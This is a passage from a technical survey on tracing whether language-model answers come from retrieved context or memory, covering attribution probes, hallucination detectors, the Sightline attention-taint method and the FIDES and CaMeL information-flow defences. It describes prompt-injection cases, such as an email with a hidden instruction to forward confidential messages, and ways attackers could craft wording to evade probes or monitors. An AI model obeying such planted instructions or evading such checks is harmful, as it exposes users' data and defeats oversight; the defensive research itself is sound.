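Brink and colleagues also tested the equivalent of the doubled case. They took SQuAD questions that the model could answer without the paragraph, then put the paragraph back in the prompt. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context, and the researchers concluded that models overwhelmingly use the context when either source alone would be enough.

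Nobody knows which source the model used for any of these answers, so the 87.1% figure describes how the probe classified them, not how accurate it was. The probe's training data also contains no examples of this situation, as the table shows.

| Prompts | Model can recall the answer | Answer is in the passage | Probe's usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki, memory examples | yes | no | memory |
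| AttriWiki, context examples | no | yes | context |
| Known question, random paragraph | yes | no | memory (92%) |
| Known question, original paragraph | yes | yes | context (87.1%) |

In training, the passage never contained a fact that the model could recall, so a probe could have separated the classes by detecting whether the fact was stored in the weights. Brink and colleagues point out that the last row excludes this, because those facts were stored and the probe still output "context". But the row doesn't show whether the model copied the answer or whether the probe outputs "context" whenever the passage has a relevant sentence containing the answer. The copying head that Basu and colleagues studied attended to the answer's position in the passage even when the model answered from memory, so a hidden state could easily contain traces of text that the answer didn't depend on.

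Islam and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. When the two sources agreed, the answer's hidden vector aligned more with memory than with context. They learned their directions by patching between prompts that told the model to use only the context, only its own knowledge, or both. The examples in which the sources agreed came mostly from questions about common sense and implicit reasoning, where models may well rely more on memory than in reading comprehension. So both results could be right, but neither study had an independent way to check.

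Unlike the two directions that Islam and colleagues use, AttriWiki's probe outputs only one probability, so it can't show that the model used both the context and its memory.

An intervention would test whether the model uses what a probe has found. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, added vectors to hidden states and could switch models from recall to copying and back, although copying was much easier to induce. Islam and colleagues moved answers along their two directions, and in 83% to 96% of cases got the answer that the model gives when explicitly told which source to follow. Brink and colleagues didn't run such a test on the direction their probe found. Even a successful test would not identify the source of a recorded answer, which is also a limit of the steering by Basu and colleagues.

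### Wrong sources and wrong answers

Brink and colleagues open with the example of a chatbot that wrongly told an Air Canada passenger they had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. The airline was later held liable. If a probe had labelled the answer as coming from memory, someone would have had a reason to check it against the policy.

An experiment tested whether such labels predict errors by pairing known questions with random paragraphs and unknown questions with their original paragraphs. Only the model's memory could supply the right answer in the first group, and only the paragraph could in the second. When the model needed its memory, the error rate was up to about 70% higher if the probe's label was "context" than if it was "memory". When the model needed the paragraph, the error rate was about 30% higher if the label was "memory" than if it was "context". For example, if the error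 rate were 20% when the label matched the needed source, a mismatch would correspond to a rate of up to about 34% in the first group and about 26% in the second.

This is a correlation, and a difficult question might lead a model both to use the wrong source and to give a wrong answer. Many answers were also wrong when the source was right. For example, the shop's assistant could copy "14 days" from the policy's paragraph about sale items when the customer actually has 37 days. A "context" label would be correct, but it would not reveal the mistake.

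### Older detectors of hallucination

Earlier work on hidden states and attention mostly tried to detect hallucinations, here meaning statements that the supplied documents contradict or don't support. The two best-known examples, *Lookback Lens* and *ReDeEP*, both try to measure how much the model relied on its context.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used only attention weights. For each head, they computed the average weight on a prompt token, $A_{\text{prompt}}$, and on a token that the model had already generated, $A_{\text{new}}$. The lookback ratio is

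$$\frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{new}}}.$$

A linear classifier then uses the ratios from all heads to predict whether a stretch of the answer is faithful to the context. The formula averages attention per token, so the ratio differs from the prompt's share of attention. If 1,000 prompt tokens receive 80% of a head's attention and 20 generated tokens receive the rest, the averages are 0.0008 and 0.01, and the ratio is only 0.07. As *LEMON* (2026) describes it, the ratio compares the whole prompt with the response generated so far, so attention to the question also counts.

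The classifier had an AUROC of 89% to 91% on passages that GPT-4o had already picked out and labeled as faithful or hallucinated. The AUROC fell to 82% to 85% when the researchers trained the classifier on summaries and tested it on question answering, or the reverse. It fell to 66% when they also replaced the picked-out passages with fixed windows of eight tokens, which is closer to real use.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured a model's use of context and memory separately. For the context score, they took the 10% of context tokens that an attention head attended to most and compared their hidden states with that of the token being generated. For the memory score, they converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities before and after a feed-forward network and measured how much the network changed them. A regression then predicted hallucinations from high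 memory scores and low context scores. On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked hallucinations, the better of their two versions had AUROCs of 75%, 82% and 75% on three Llama models. The best existing probes on hidden states reached 72%, 81% and 71%.

The memory score treats whatever a feed-forward network adds as stored knowledge, an assumption as doubtful here as it was for the routes of Ferrando and Voita. The method also targets hallucination, whereas AttriWiki targets the answer's source. "Canberra" recalled from memory is not a hallucination if the travel page supports it, while a number misread from the policy is a hallucination even though it came from the supplied context.

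Later detectors build on these ideas. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. *RAGognizer* (2026) builds the detector into the model and trains the two together, which made hallucinations easier to detect and less frequent. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes scores like those of *ReDeEP* in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and uses them to detect hallucinations in answers from GPT-4.1 mini. Like GIF scores from a small model, these scores can't measure what the larger model recalled, so they must detect something else that accompanies hallucinations.

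### A probe beside a taint label

Taint tracking labels an output according to the operations that produced it, and it never misses an influence if its propagation rule is sound. A probe instead classifies a hidden state by its resemblance to training examples. It learns features that correlated with copying or recall in those examples, and there is no guaranteed limit on its error rate on other text. Someone who controls a retrieved page might find wording that shifts the hidden state toward the probe's "memory" class, a risk that Brink and colleagues did not test.

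The probe also covers fewer cases than a label does. It was trained on names and reportedly struggles when an answer contains no clear name. It doesn't identify which of several retrieved pages the model used. A hidden instruction to forward a customer's file changes what an agent does without supplying a fact, so neither of the probe's two classifications, context or memory, applies.

The probe does at least distinguish some answers, whereas the plain taint rule attaches the same labels to all of them. It needs almost no extra computation, because the model produces the hidden states anyway. Preparing the probe for a new model took about ten hours on one graphics processor and a few dollars of GPT-4o mini usage. Each new model or update requires repeating this work.

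Whether its alarms are useful depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers ignore the retrieved document, and the probe is right 92% of the time on each class. Among 1,000 answers, 100 ignore the document and the probe flags 92 of them. It also wrongly flags 8% of the other 900, which is 72. The share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{92}{92 + 72} \approx 56\%.$$

If only 1% of answers ignored the document, the share would fall to about 10%. If 10% of answers still ignored it but the probe were right only 72.4% of the time, as in the test with misleading paragraphs, the share would be 23%.

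An answer without an alarm is more reassuring in the first case, because the probe passes 836 of the 1,000 answers and only 8 of those, about 1%, did not use the document. But that share is low mostly because only 10% of all the answers did not use the document. The 1% figure also assumes that the probe's 92% accuracy holds for the shop's own questions, which someone would have to check on answers whose source they already know.

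## Sightline, taint propagation over attention with a bounded miss rate

In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues seek a middle ground between a probe and the plain taint rule. Their method is the most direct transfer of taint analysis to transformers. They prove a version of the taint rule in which attention sets the strength of each label. They then train a classifier to remove labels that don't belong, and use statistics to limit how often it wrongly removes a label.

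### Which inputs reached the output

Many programs build prompts from a template such as "Answer {question} using {documents}", filling the placeholders in braces each time they run. Xu and colleagues take the finished prompt and the model's output from a recorded call and decide which placeholders' contents reached the output. A program analysis can then keep the labels of those placeholders and drop the rest.

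A placeholder reaches the output if the output visibly reflects its content. This includes content that the model copied, translated or summarised, and content that determined a decision, a number or the format. The placeholder doesn't reach the output if the model ignored it, refused the request or lacked the context to use it.

This definition comes from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, which introduced PRISM, a labelling method that needs no access to the model's internals. Three language models from different companies receive the prompt, the placeholder's value and the output, and assign labels from a set of 25 that describe what happened to the content. For example, the output might repeat the phrase "GDP of France" exactly, reduce a product review to the score "4", or show no trace of a system prompt. The models then receive one another's labels and reasons for up to three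 rounds, and a label is kept if at least two of them agree on it. A placeholder counts as not reaching the output only if all its labels are "ignored", "missing context", "missing capabilities" or "policy refusal".

PRISM's labels improved the search for dangerous flows in real programs. On the 353 pairs of inputs and operations described earlier, combining the labels with a language model that traced the program's code gave an F1 score of 81.7%. Flagging every pair scored 47.5%, and the best model working without the labels scored 62.8%. But each labeller took about 13 seconds and cost about four cents per placeholder, so Xu and colleagues trained Sightline to reproduce such labels from attention weights.

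Reach differs from local flow, which Štorek and colleagues bound with GIF. In the refund case, the policy reaches the answer "37 days" even when the model's confidence makes the local flow almost zero. Sightline's attention theorems concern local flow, while its classifier and miss-rate bound concern reach.

### The bound for one head

Suppose the vector at position $i$ changes slightly, and a head at a later position $t$ attends to it with weight $a_{ti}$. The head's output is $W_O$ times the weighted average of the value vectors, $\bar v_t = \sum_k a_{tk} v_k$. The change can affect this output in only two ways.

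The first is through the value. If $v_i$ changes by $\delta v_i$, the average changes by $a_{ti}\,\delta v_i$.

The second is through the key. If $k_i$ changes by $\delta k_i$, the score for position $i$ changes by $q_t \cdot \delta k_i / \sqrt d$. Softmax then raises or lowers the weight on position $i$ and adjusts all the others to keep the total at 1. The derivative of $a_{ti}$ with respect to this score is $a_{ti}(1-a_{ti})$, and the derivative of any other weight $a_{tk}$ is $-a_{tk}a_{ti}$. Multiplying these by the value vectors and adding them up gives $a_{ti}(v_i - \bar v_t)$. To first order, the whole change in the head's output is therefore

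$$\delta o_t = a_{ti}\, W_O\left[\delta v_i + (v_i - \bar v_t)\,\frac{q_t\cdot \delta k_i}{\sqrt d}\right].$$

For example, suppose the values are single numbers and $W_O$ is 1. A head gives the refund policy a weight of 0.1 and the shop's instructions a weight of 0.9. Their values are 4 and 0, so the weighted average is 0.4. Raising the policy's value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.01. Raising its score by 0.1 raises the output by about $0.1 \times (4-0.4) \times 0.1 = 0.036$, because the policy's weight rises slightly and the instructions' weight falls.

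The factor $a_{ti}$ multiplies both terms. The sizes of the weight matrices and vectors limit everything in the brackets, so the head can pass on at most $a_{ti}\,c_{ti}$ times the original change, where $c_{ti}$ combines those sizes. The calculation shows that the key route, in which a document draws attention away from other text, is also weak to first order when the head barely attends to the document.

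### Taint with a strength

Xu and colleagues then carry the bound through the layers. They give every position in the span under study a taint of 1 and every other position a taint of 0. Each layer updates the taint by

$$\theta_t^{\ell+1} = \Lambda_t^\ell\,\theta_t^\ell + \rho_t^\ell \sum_{i<t}\sum_h a_{ti}^{\ell h}\,c_{ti}^{\ell h}\,\theta_i^\ell,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The constant $\Lambda$ limits how much the layer can amplify taint already at a position, and $\rho$ does the same for what arrives from other positions and then passes through the feed-forward network.

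The three-token example from the discussion of rollout shows the arithmetic. With all the constants set to 1 and a starting taint of 1 on the document, the taints of the document, the question and the answer position after the first layer are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. In the second layer, the answer position keeps its 0.2 and gains 0.1 directly from the document and $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ through the question, for a total of 0.72. Taint follows the same routes as rollout, but the result is an upper limit on sensitivity rather than a share of the answer. The constants also account for the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, which rollout leaves out.

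By the theorem, a small change to the span can alter the vector at position $t$ by at most $\theta_t$ times the size of that change. If no chain of attention weights leads from the span to the answer, $\theta_t$ is zero and so is the local flow that GIF measures. Xu and colleagues proved this and their other results in Lean, partly by building on GIF's computer-checked proof.

The condition is hard to meet, however. With full attention, some chain always leads from the document to the answer, so the theorem alone can rule out an influence only where the model's design blocks attention, as in sliding-window layers, which attend only to nearby text. The numerical limit would probably be of little use either, because the constants multiply over dozens of layers. Xu and colleagues use the theorem to choose what to measure. In Qwen3-8B, attention straight from the answer's positions to a placeholder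 accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing that placeholder. Adding routes with one intermediate stop didn't make the final verdicts more accurate, so Sightline measures only the direct route.

### Why the weights alone cannot decide

High attention to a span doesn't guarantee that the span has any minimum influence. A head can attend almost entirely to a span and still output zero, if the matrices that turn a position's vector into the head's output multiply to zero. Even when the output isn't zero, a second head with the same attention and the opposite matrix product would cancel it exactly.

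Low attention doesn't rule out an influence either. In the counterexample, a head splits its attention between the document and a neutral position with a score of 0. The document's score is $20u$, where the number $u$ represents its content. The recorded document has $u=-1$, so the head gives it a weight of only $2.1\times10^{-9}$. With $u=1$, the head would attend to it almost entirely, and the answer would flip. A head that attends to the words "final sale" could behave this way. The shop's policy doesn't contain those words, so the head would give it almost no weight, and the assistant would accept the return because the words are missing. This is an implicit flow, like the one on line 4 of the toy program, because the answer depends on a branch that the model didn't take.

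The data contained no case this extreme. Each of the 11,746 true flows that Xu and colleagues recorded in Qwen3-8B had a weight of at least 0.01 in 11 or more heads, and the median flow reached that weight in over 1,000 of the model's 1,152 heads. But they counted a flow as true only if the output visibly reflected the input, and labellers could easily overlook an influence whose only effect is two missing words.

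Xu and colleagues show that adding up attention into a score and setting a cut-off can fail whenever the score can only rise with attention. Suppose head A gives span 0 a weight of 0.6 and span 1 a weight of 0.4, and passes on their content in those proportions. Head C attends only to span 0 and writes −0.6 times its content. The two contributions from span 0 cancel, so only span 1 affects the output, even though span 0 receives more attention.

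| | Attention in head A | Attention in head C | Total effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| Span 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both heads attend more to span 0, so any score that rises with attention ranks the unused span first. Subtracting head C's attention from head A's correctly ranks the used span first, with a score of 0.4 against −0.4. A useful classifier therefore needs some negative coefficients, but the theorem's upper limit then no longer supports its verdicts. In a test on Qwen3-8B, forbidding negative coefficients reduced the AUROC from 96.5% to about 92%.

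### A second channel in hybrid models

The theorem assumes that only attention carries information between positions. Hybrid models break this assumption because their state-space layers keep a running memory of the text. At each position, such a layer weakens the memory and then adds new information to it, both by amounts that depend on the text at that position.

Suppose the memory holds the number 5 from the shop's instructions. A word in a retrieved page makes the layer multiply the memory by $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$ and adds nothing of its own. The memory falls to 0.25, which nearly erases the instructions, but a tracker that measures how much of the page's content reaches a later position would find none. Xu and colleagues prove that this effect doesn't depend on how much later positions take from the page. In an attention head, by contrast, the key route always includes the weight $a_{ti}$.

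The hybrid model in Sightline's tests, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, has 21 state-space layers and four attention layers. Sightline measures only the attention layers, so the theorem doesn't cover anything that travels through the state-space layers.

### From attention to a verdict

To assess a recorded call, Sightline runs the model once over the prompt and the finished output. In every head, it measures how strongly the positions that predict the answer attend to each placeholder, and computes three statistics. For example, a head might give the refund policy a weight of 0.80 when the model predicts "37" and 0.10 when it predicts "days".

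- The mean over the answer's tokens is 0.45.
- The peak is 0.80. This helps when only one token of a long answer depends on the placeholder.
- The share compares the mean with the head's average attention to the whole prompt. If that is 0.60, the share is 0.75. The calculation leaves out the prompt's first token, which many heads attend to whatever it contains.

Sightline takes logarithms of these numbers, which gives 3,456 features for Qwen3-8B. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, combines them into one score. In one test example, the model made a short decision about a query and attended to a delimiter in the prompt without using it. The query scored +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

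Keeping the heads separate matters more than the choice of statistics. Averaging the heads in each layer, as rollout does, lowered macro-F1 by 6.6 to 13.7 points. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, did not improve results on Qwen3-8B.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

The theorems don't determine how low a score must be before an analysis can safely drop a label. Sightline sets this threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score, even a poor one, into a decision with a known average error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains the method in detail.

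Suppose we accept missing 10% of true flows and have 19 true flows whose scores we know. We set the threshold at the second-lowest score. Now a new true flow arrives. If it is just like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and it falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the two lowest. The chance of a miss is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%. In general, with $n$ known flows and an accepted miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

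$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\text{miss}] \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 known flows. With fewer, $k$ is zero and the method has to report everything. A poor score still satisfies the guarantee, but it needs a threshold so low that the method clears hardly any inputs.

Here, "just like the others" means that the flows are exchangeable, or equally likely to have come in any order. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable, but several flows from the same program are not, because they share templates and a method tends to miss them together. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, face the same problem with medical records that contain several measurements per patient. One of their solutions draws one measurement at random from each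 patient. Xu and colleagues likewise draw one true flow at random from each repository family, meaning a code repository and its copies. The threshold then depends on the draw. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) warns that results can vary a lot because this method discards much of the available data.

### Results on unseen programs

Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on 8,105 pairs of placeholders and outputs from open-source Python projects. They tested it on 4,918 pairs for each of four models, from 2,103 repository families absent from the training data. Three language models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) supplied the labels in the same way as in PRISM. Their agreement before discussion was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

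For each model, the table compares Sightline with the best of seven other methods. The lower three rows give the percentage of unused inputs that each method cleared when calibrated to miss 1% of true flows.

| | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, Sightline | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Macro-F1, best other method | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
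| Cleared, Sightline | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| Cleared, best other method | 29.4 | 22.4 | 37.7 | 26.8 |
| Cleared, Sightline calibrated on the older projects | 56.2 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 43.8 |

The plain taint rule reports every input, so it clears none, and its macro-F1 is about 47. Sightline's lead in macro-F1 is statistically significant on the three ordinary transformers but not on the hybrid. The other methods still trailed Sightline by 3.2 to 23.8 points when they had the same training labels and information about text lengths, so Sightline's advantage doesn't come only from having labelled examples.

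The last row is the more realistic test, because a company would usually calibrate the threshold on one set of programs and use it on another. Sightline still missed about 1% of true flows in that test.

In a separate experiment that didn't depend on anyone's judgment, Xu and colleagues planted a unique name, word, number or web address in a placeholder and kept the outputs that repeated it exactly. Like the number 37 in the refund policy, a unique planted value can't come from memory, so these flows are certain. Sightline reported all 476 of them across the four models, while AttnTrace, which also relies on attention, found 34% to 76%. These flows are also the easiest to detect, because the answer copies the planted text exactly.

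Sightline did less well on flows that are harder to detect. Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs included 84 true flows in which one replacement value left the output unchanged but another changed it. For example, replacing 37 days with 45 still gives "yes", but replacing it with 14 doesn't. Sightline detected 79.8% of these flows, compared with 61.9% for ContextCite and 46.4% for removing the input.

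Sightline judged a call in a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, while GIF took 7 to 14 times as long. Collecting the statistics while the model writes adds about 2% to generation time.

### How often a cleared input was used after all

Missing 1% of true flows doesn't mean that 99% of the "not used" verdicts are right. Among 1,000 placeholders in these programs, about 870 reach the output and 130 do not. If Sightline clears 60% of the unused ones, that is 78. If it also misses 1% of the true flows, it wrongly clears about 9 more. Then

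$$\frac{9}{78+9} \approx 10\%$$

of the cleared inputs did affect the output. This is a rough figure, because the 1% rate gives every repository family equal weight, not every placeholder. In a RAG system where half of the retrieved pages go unused, the same rates would give 300 correct verdicts and 5 wrong ones, an error rate of less than 2%. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the system ignores its documents before relying on a negative verdict.

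The 1% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a formula for the distribution of the error rate for a single set. With 1,000 independent calibration flows and no tied scores, it gives a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%, though it would rarely be far above. Xu and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold that reduces this chance to 10%. With 1,000 flows, this means using the sixth-lowest score instead of the tenth. With the stricter threshold, Sightline cleared 33.7% to 58.0% of unused inputs.

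An average can also hide a rare kind of flow that the method nearly always misses. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proves that if a method limits the overall error rate to $\alpha$, the error rate for a kind of case that makes up a fraction $p$ of the total can be as high as $\alpha/p$. If hidden instructions make up 1% of the true flows, a method could miss every one of them and still satisfy a 1% limit. In the paper's tests on tool calls under attack, the overall error rate was 2.9%, but the failure rate on the fields that the attackers targeted was 100%.

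The remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of case. Xu and colleagues did this for five levels of model confidence, because misses are most common when the model is confident. The miss rate stayed below 1% at every level, and Sightline still cleared 42.5% to 61.0% of the unused inputs. Someone worried about hidden instructions could calibrate on those alone, but would need at least 99 independent examples to limit the miss rate to 1%.

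No such division can guarantee the error rate for a single answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when cases vary continuously, a method that guarantees its error rate for each individual case, whatever the distribution of the data, must give uninformative results. The 1% limit also no longer applies if an attacker finds wording that lowers a planted instruction's score, because those calls are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

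This concern also applies, less seriously, to the test data. Xu and colleagues couldn't run the original programs with real users, so they had a language model read the code and invent a plausible value for each placeholder. Three of the researchers independently judged 95 of 100 values plausible. When other models invented new values for 100 placeholders, the verdict stayed the same for 96% to 98%. This is good evidence that the invented values didn't distort the labels much. It is weaker evidence about long retrieved documents in a working product, and a shop would have to calibrate again on its own calls.

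### Reading a closed model through an open one

Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal its attention weights. For such models, Sightline gives the recorded prompt and output to an open model and measures that model's attention instead. Xu and colleagues tested this by treating each of their four models as closed and running its recorded calls through the other three. On average, macro-F1 was 0.4 points lower than with the model's own attention, and the differences ranged from −4.2 to +3.2 points. With Qwen3-8B's attention, scores were 14.3 to 15.5 points higher than those from searching for shared text.

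This makes the method much more practical, but it also limits what a verdict can mean. The theorem describes only the reading model's computation. If a different model's attention works equally well, the scores must mostly capture how the output relates to the prompt, not how the original model produced it. All three ordinary transformers even read Nemotron's calls more accurately than Nemotron did.

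The same is true of the labels, because the labellers saw only text. In one of PRISM's errors, a system prompt was labelled "ignored" although it had shaped the output's style. Sightline could learn to repeat such mistakes, and the tests would count them as correct. Still, Sightline does more than reproduce a language model's opinion. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B directly whether each input reached the output, it answered yes for more than 98% of the pairs, while the classifier trained on its attention weights separated them well.

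### Copies in the prompt and copies in memory

Duplicated content hardly affects Sightline, though it defeats methods that remove one span at a time. In the test with two extra copies of a value, Sightline's AUROC was 99.0% to 100.0%. The model can attend to all the copies, and Sightline doesn't depend on what would happen if one were missing.

The experiment didn't test the doubled case, where the weights also hold a copy. Someone could test this by fine-tuning a model on a page and comparing Sightline's scores before and after, as Trinh and colleagues did with four other methods. The score for the travel page would probably stay high, because the copying head that Basu and colleagues studied attended to the answer's position in a passage even when the model answered from memory.

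It is unclear whether a high score would then be an error. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* labels 6% of the pairs as having outputs that draw mostly on common knowledge, but counts their inputs as reaching the output because they may still influence which knowledge the model uses. That is sensible for security, where a page that steers the answer is a risk even if it supplies no words. However, it puts answers recalled from memory in the same class as answers copied from the page.

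In the shop's three cases, Sightline should therefore report the policy as a source of "37 days", clear the policy in the memory case, and report the travel page in the doubled case. When it clears every retrieved document, only the question and the weights remain as possible sources, which suggests the answer came from memory, subject to the error rate for cleared inputs. When it reports a document, an overseer has reason to treat the answer as no more trustworthy than that document, but still can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

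## FIDES and permissive labels, which track sources outside the model

Sightline limits its misses only on average, so it can still miss the one document that an attacker wrote. For an agent that can send email or move money, an overseer may prefer a rule that needs no estimate of what happened inside the model. Under such a rule, the program around the model labels all the text that goes in, assumes that all of it influenced the output, and checks the labels before the agent acts.

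*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues built this way at Microsoft. FIDES is designed to stop prompt injection, but it applies the plain taint rule in a real agent, so its test results also show the drawbacks of over-tainting.

### Labels on a conversation

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

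An agent works in a loop. The program sends the conversation so far to the model, which either requests a tool call or gives a final answer. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats the loop. FIDES adds labels to this loop.

1. A tool's result takes the labels of the data the tool read. A stranger's email is untrusted, for example, and its readers are the sender and the recipients.
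2. The model's reply takes the join of the labels of everything in the conversation.
3. Before any tool runs, a policy engine checks the labels of the request and its arguments. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the labels are trusted. Another allows data to leave only if everyone who would receive it may already read it.

The model's weights have no label of their own in this scheme, because Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted and public.

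The second step causes trouble because a conversation only grows, so its label can only become more restrictive. Suppose an employee of the shop asks an agent to look up a supplier on the web and then book a courier for an unrelated order. The web page is untrusted, so every later reply is labeled untrusted too, and the engine blocks the booking.

Confidentiality labels build up in the same way. In an example from Microsoft's June 2026 post *Information-flow control*, an agent working for Alex reads an email from Priya with sales figures, then one from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Anything the agent writes next may go only to Alex. This rule correctly holds back a reply to Marco that mentions the figures, but it also holds back a reply about lunch.

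### One task through FIDES

FIDES reduces this build-up by keeping data with restrictive labels out of the conversation. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the conversation's, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the planner (the model that chooses the tool calls) only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, and the program fills in the stored data.

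Suppose the employee asks the agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. One email comes from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential messages. In a plain agent, the planner reads all three emails, which makes the conversation untrusted. The engine then blocks the message to the colleague, whereas FIDES can complete the task.

1. The planner requests the three emails. The conversation contains only the employee's request and is trusted.
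2. The program stores the untrusted text in a variable, `emails`, and adds only that name to the conversation, which stays trusted.
3. The planner asks a second, isolated model to summarise `emails`. This model reads the hidden instruction but has no tools with which to carry it out. Its summary goes into another untrusted variable, `summary`.
4. The planner asks to send `summary` to the colleague. The request and the recipient come from a trusted conversation, and the shop's policy accepts untrusted text in the body of a message, so the engine allows the call. If the shop also enforces the confidentiality policy, the colleague must be among the readers of all three emails.

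The stranger can still spoil the summary, perhaps by making the isolated model return nothing, but can't choose the recipient or start another tool call.

The planner sometimes needs information from the hidden text to choose its next step. If the employee says "put any meeting request in my calendar", the next step depends on whether the text contains one. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's output to true or false and record in the label that the value carries at most one bit. A policy may then accept that bit even though it is untrusted. This deliberately allows the implicit flow from line 4 of the toy program, but limits it to one bit.

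### The guarantee and its price

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy. Under this property, if the sequence of tool calls from one run is kept fixed, changing the secret data cannot change what those calls write where an outsider can see it. The outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent chose to make. Noninterference would prevent that too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then make almost no calls with visible effects.

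Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks, with and without planted instructions. With the policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that the researchers inspected by hand and decided the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

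The zeros are weak evidence of whether a company could label its own data correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were based on where the attacks would be.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when they were not under attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

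| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Plain, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Label creep halves the plain agent's usefulness. Hiding data recovers 8 points, but FIDES with checks still scores 34 points below an agent with no protection. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model, but they measured it with the checks off, so it includes the loss from working with variables but not the loss from blocked actions.

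Some of the lost tasks ought to fail, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has an experimental version, which keeps one label for the whole conversation and so is closer to the plain agent in the table.

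### Labels on the code an agent writes

CaMeL, another system from 2025, has its planner write a program, and an interpreter labels the program's values as it runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that this tracking misses the kind of implicit flow that Denning described in 1976. When a secret makes the program skip a change to a variable, the variable's label stays public.

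Garby and colleagues avoid the gap with a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value has a label and a conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. They proved in Lean that every program in the language satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. The theorem does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. A programmer can relax an integrity label only with an explicit command, which a reviewer can find.

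On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. With those checks on, CaMeL completed half as many.

The proof covers the program around the model. The model remains a closed box, and its reply inherits the label of the whole conversation. *SPA* (2026), which checks the labels in an agent's plan step by step, applies the same rule to the output of its isolated model. So these systems block ways a label could be lost, but they don't remove labels that shouldn't be there. Štorek and colleagues criticize the whole approach for this, saying it tracks flow mostly around the model and rarely through it.

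### Keeping only the labels the answer needed

Before FIDES, several of the same researchers proposed a way to drop unnecessary labels. The method, from *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024), looks for a less restrictive set of documents that would have supported the same answer.

1. Run the model on the question and all the documents, $C$, to get an answer $y$.
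2. Pick a less restrictive label and keep only the documents it permits, $C'$. Measure how well the model predicts $y$ from these.
3. If the prediction is nearly as good, accept the label and try still less restrictive ones. If not, abandon that branch of the search.
4. Choose one of the least restrictive labels that passed. Run the model again on only the permitted documents, and return the new answer with the new label.

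"Nearly as good" means that the answer's perplexity rises by at most a tolerance $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C') - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C) \le \lambda, \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid C) = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid C)\Bigr)^{-1/n},$$

where $p(y_i \mid C)$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given the question, the documents and the earlier tokens.

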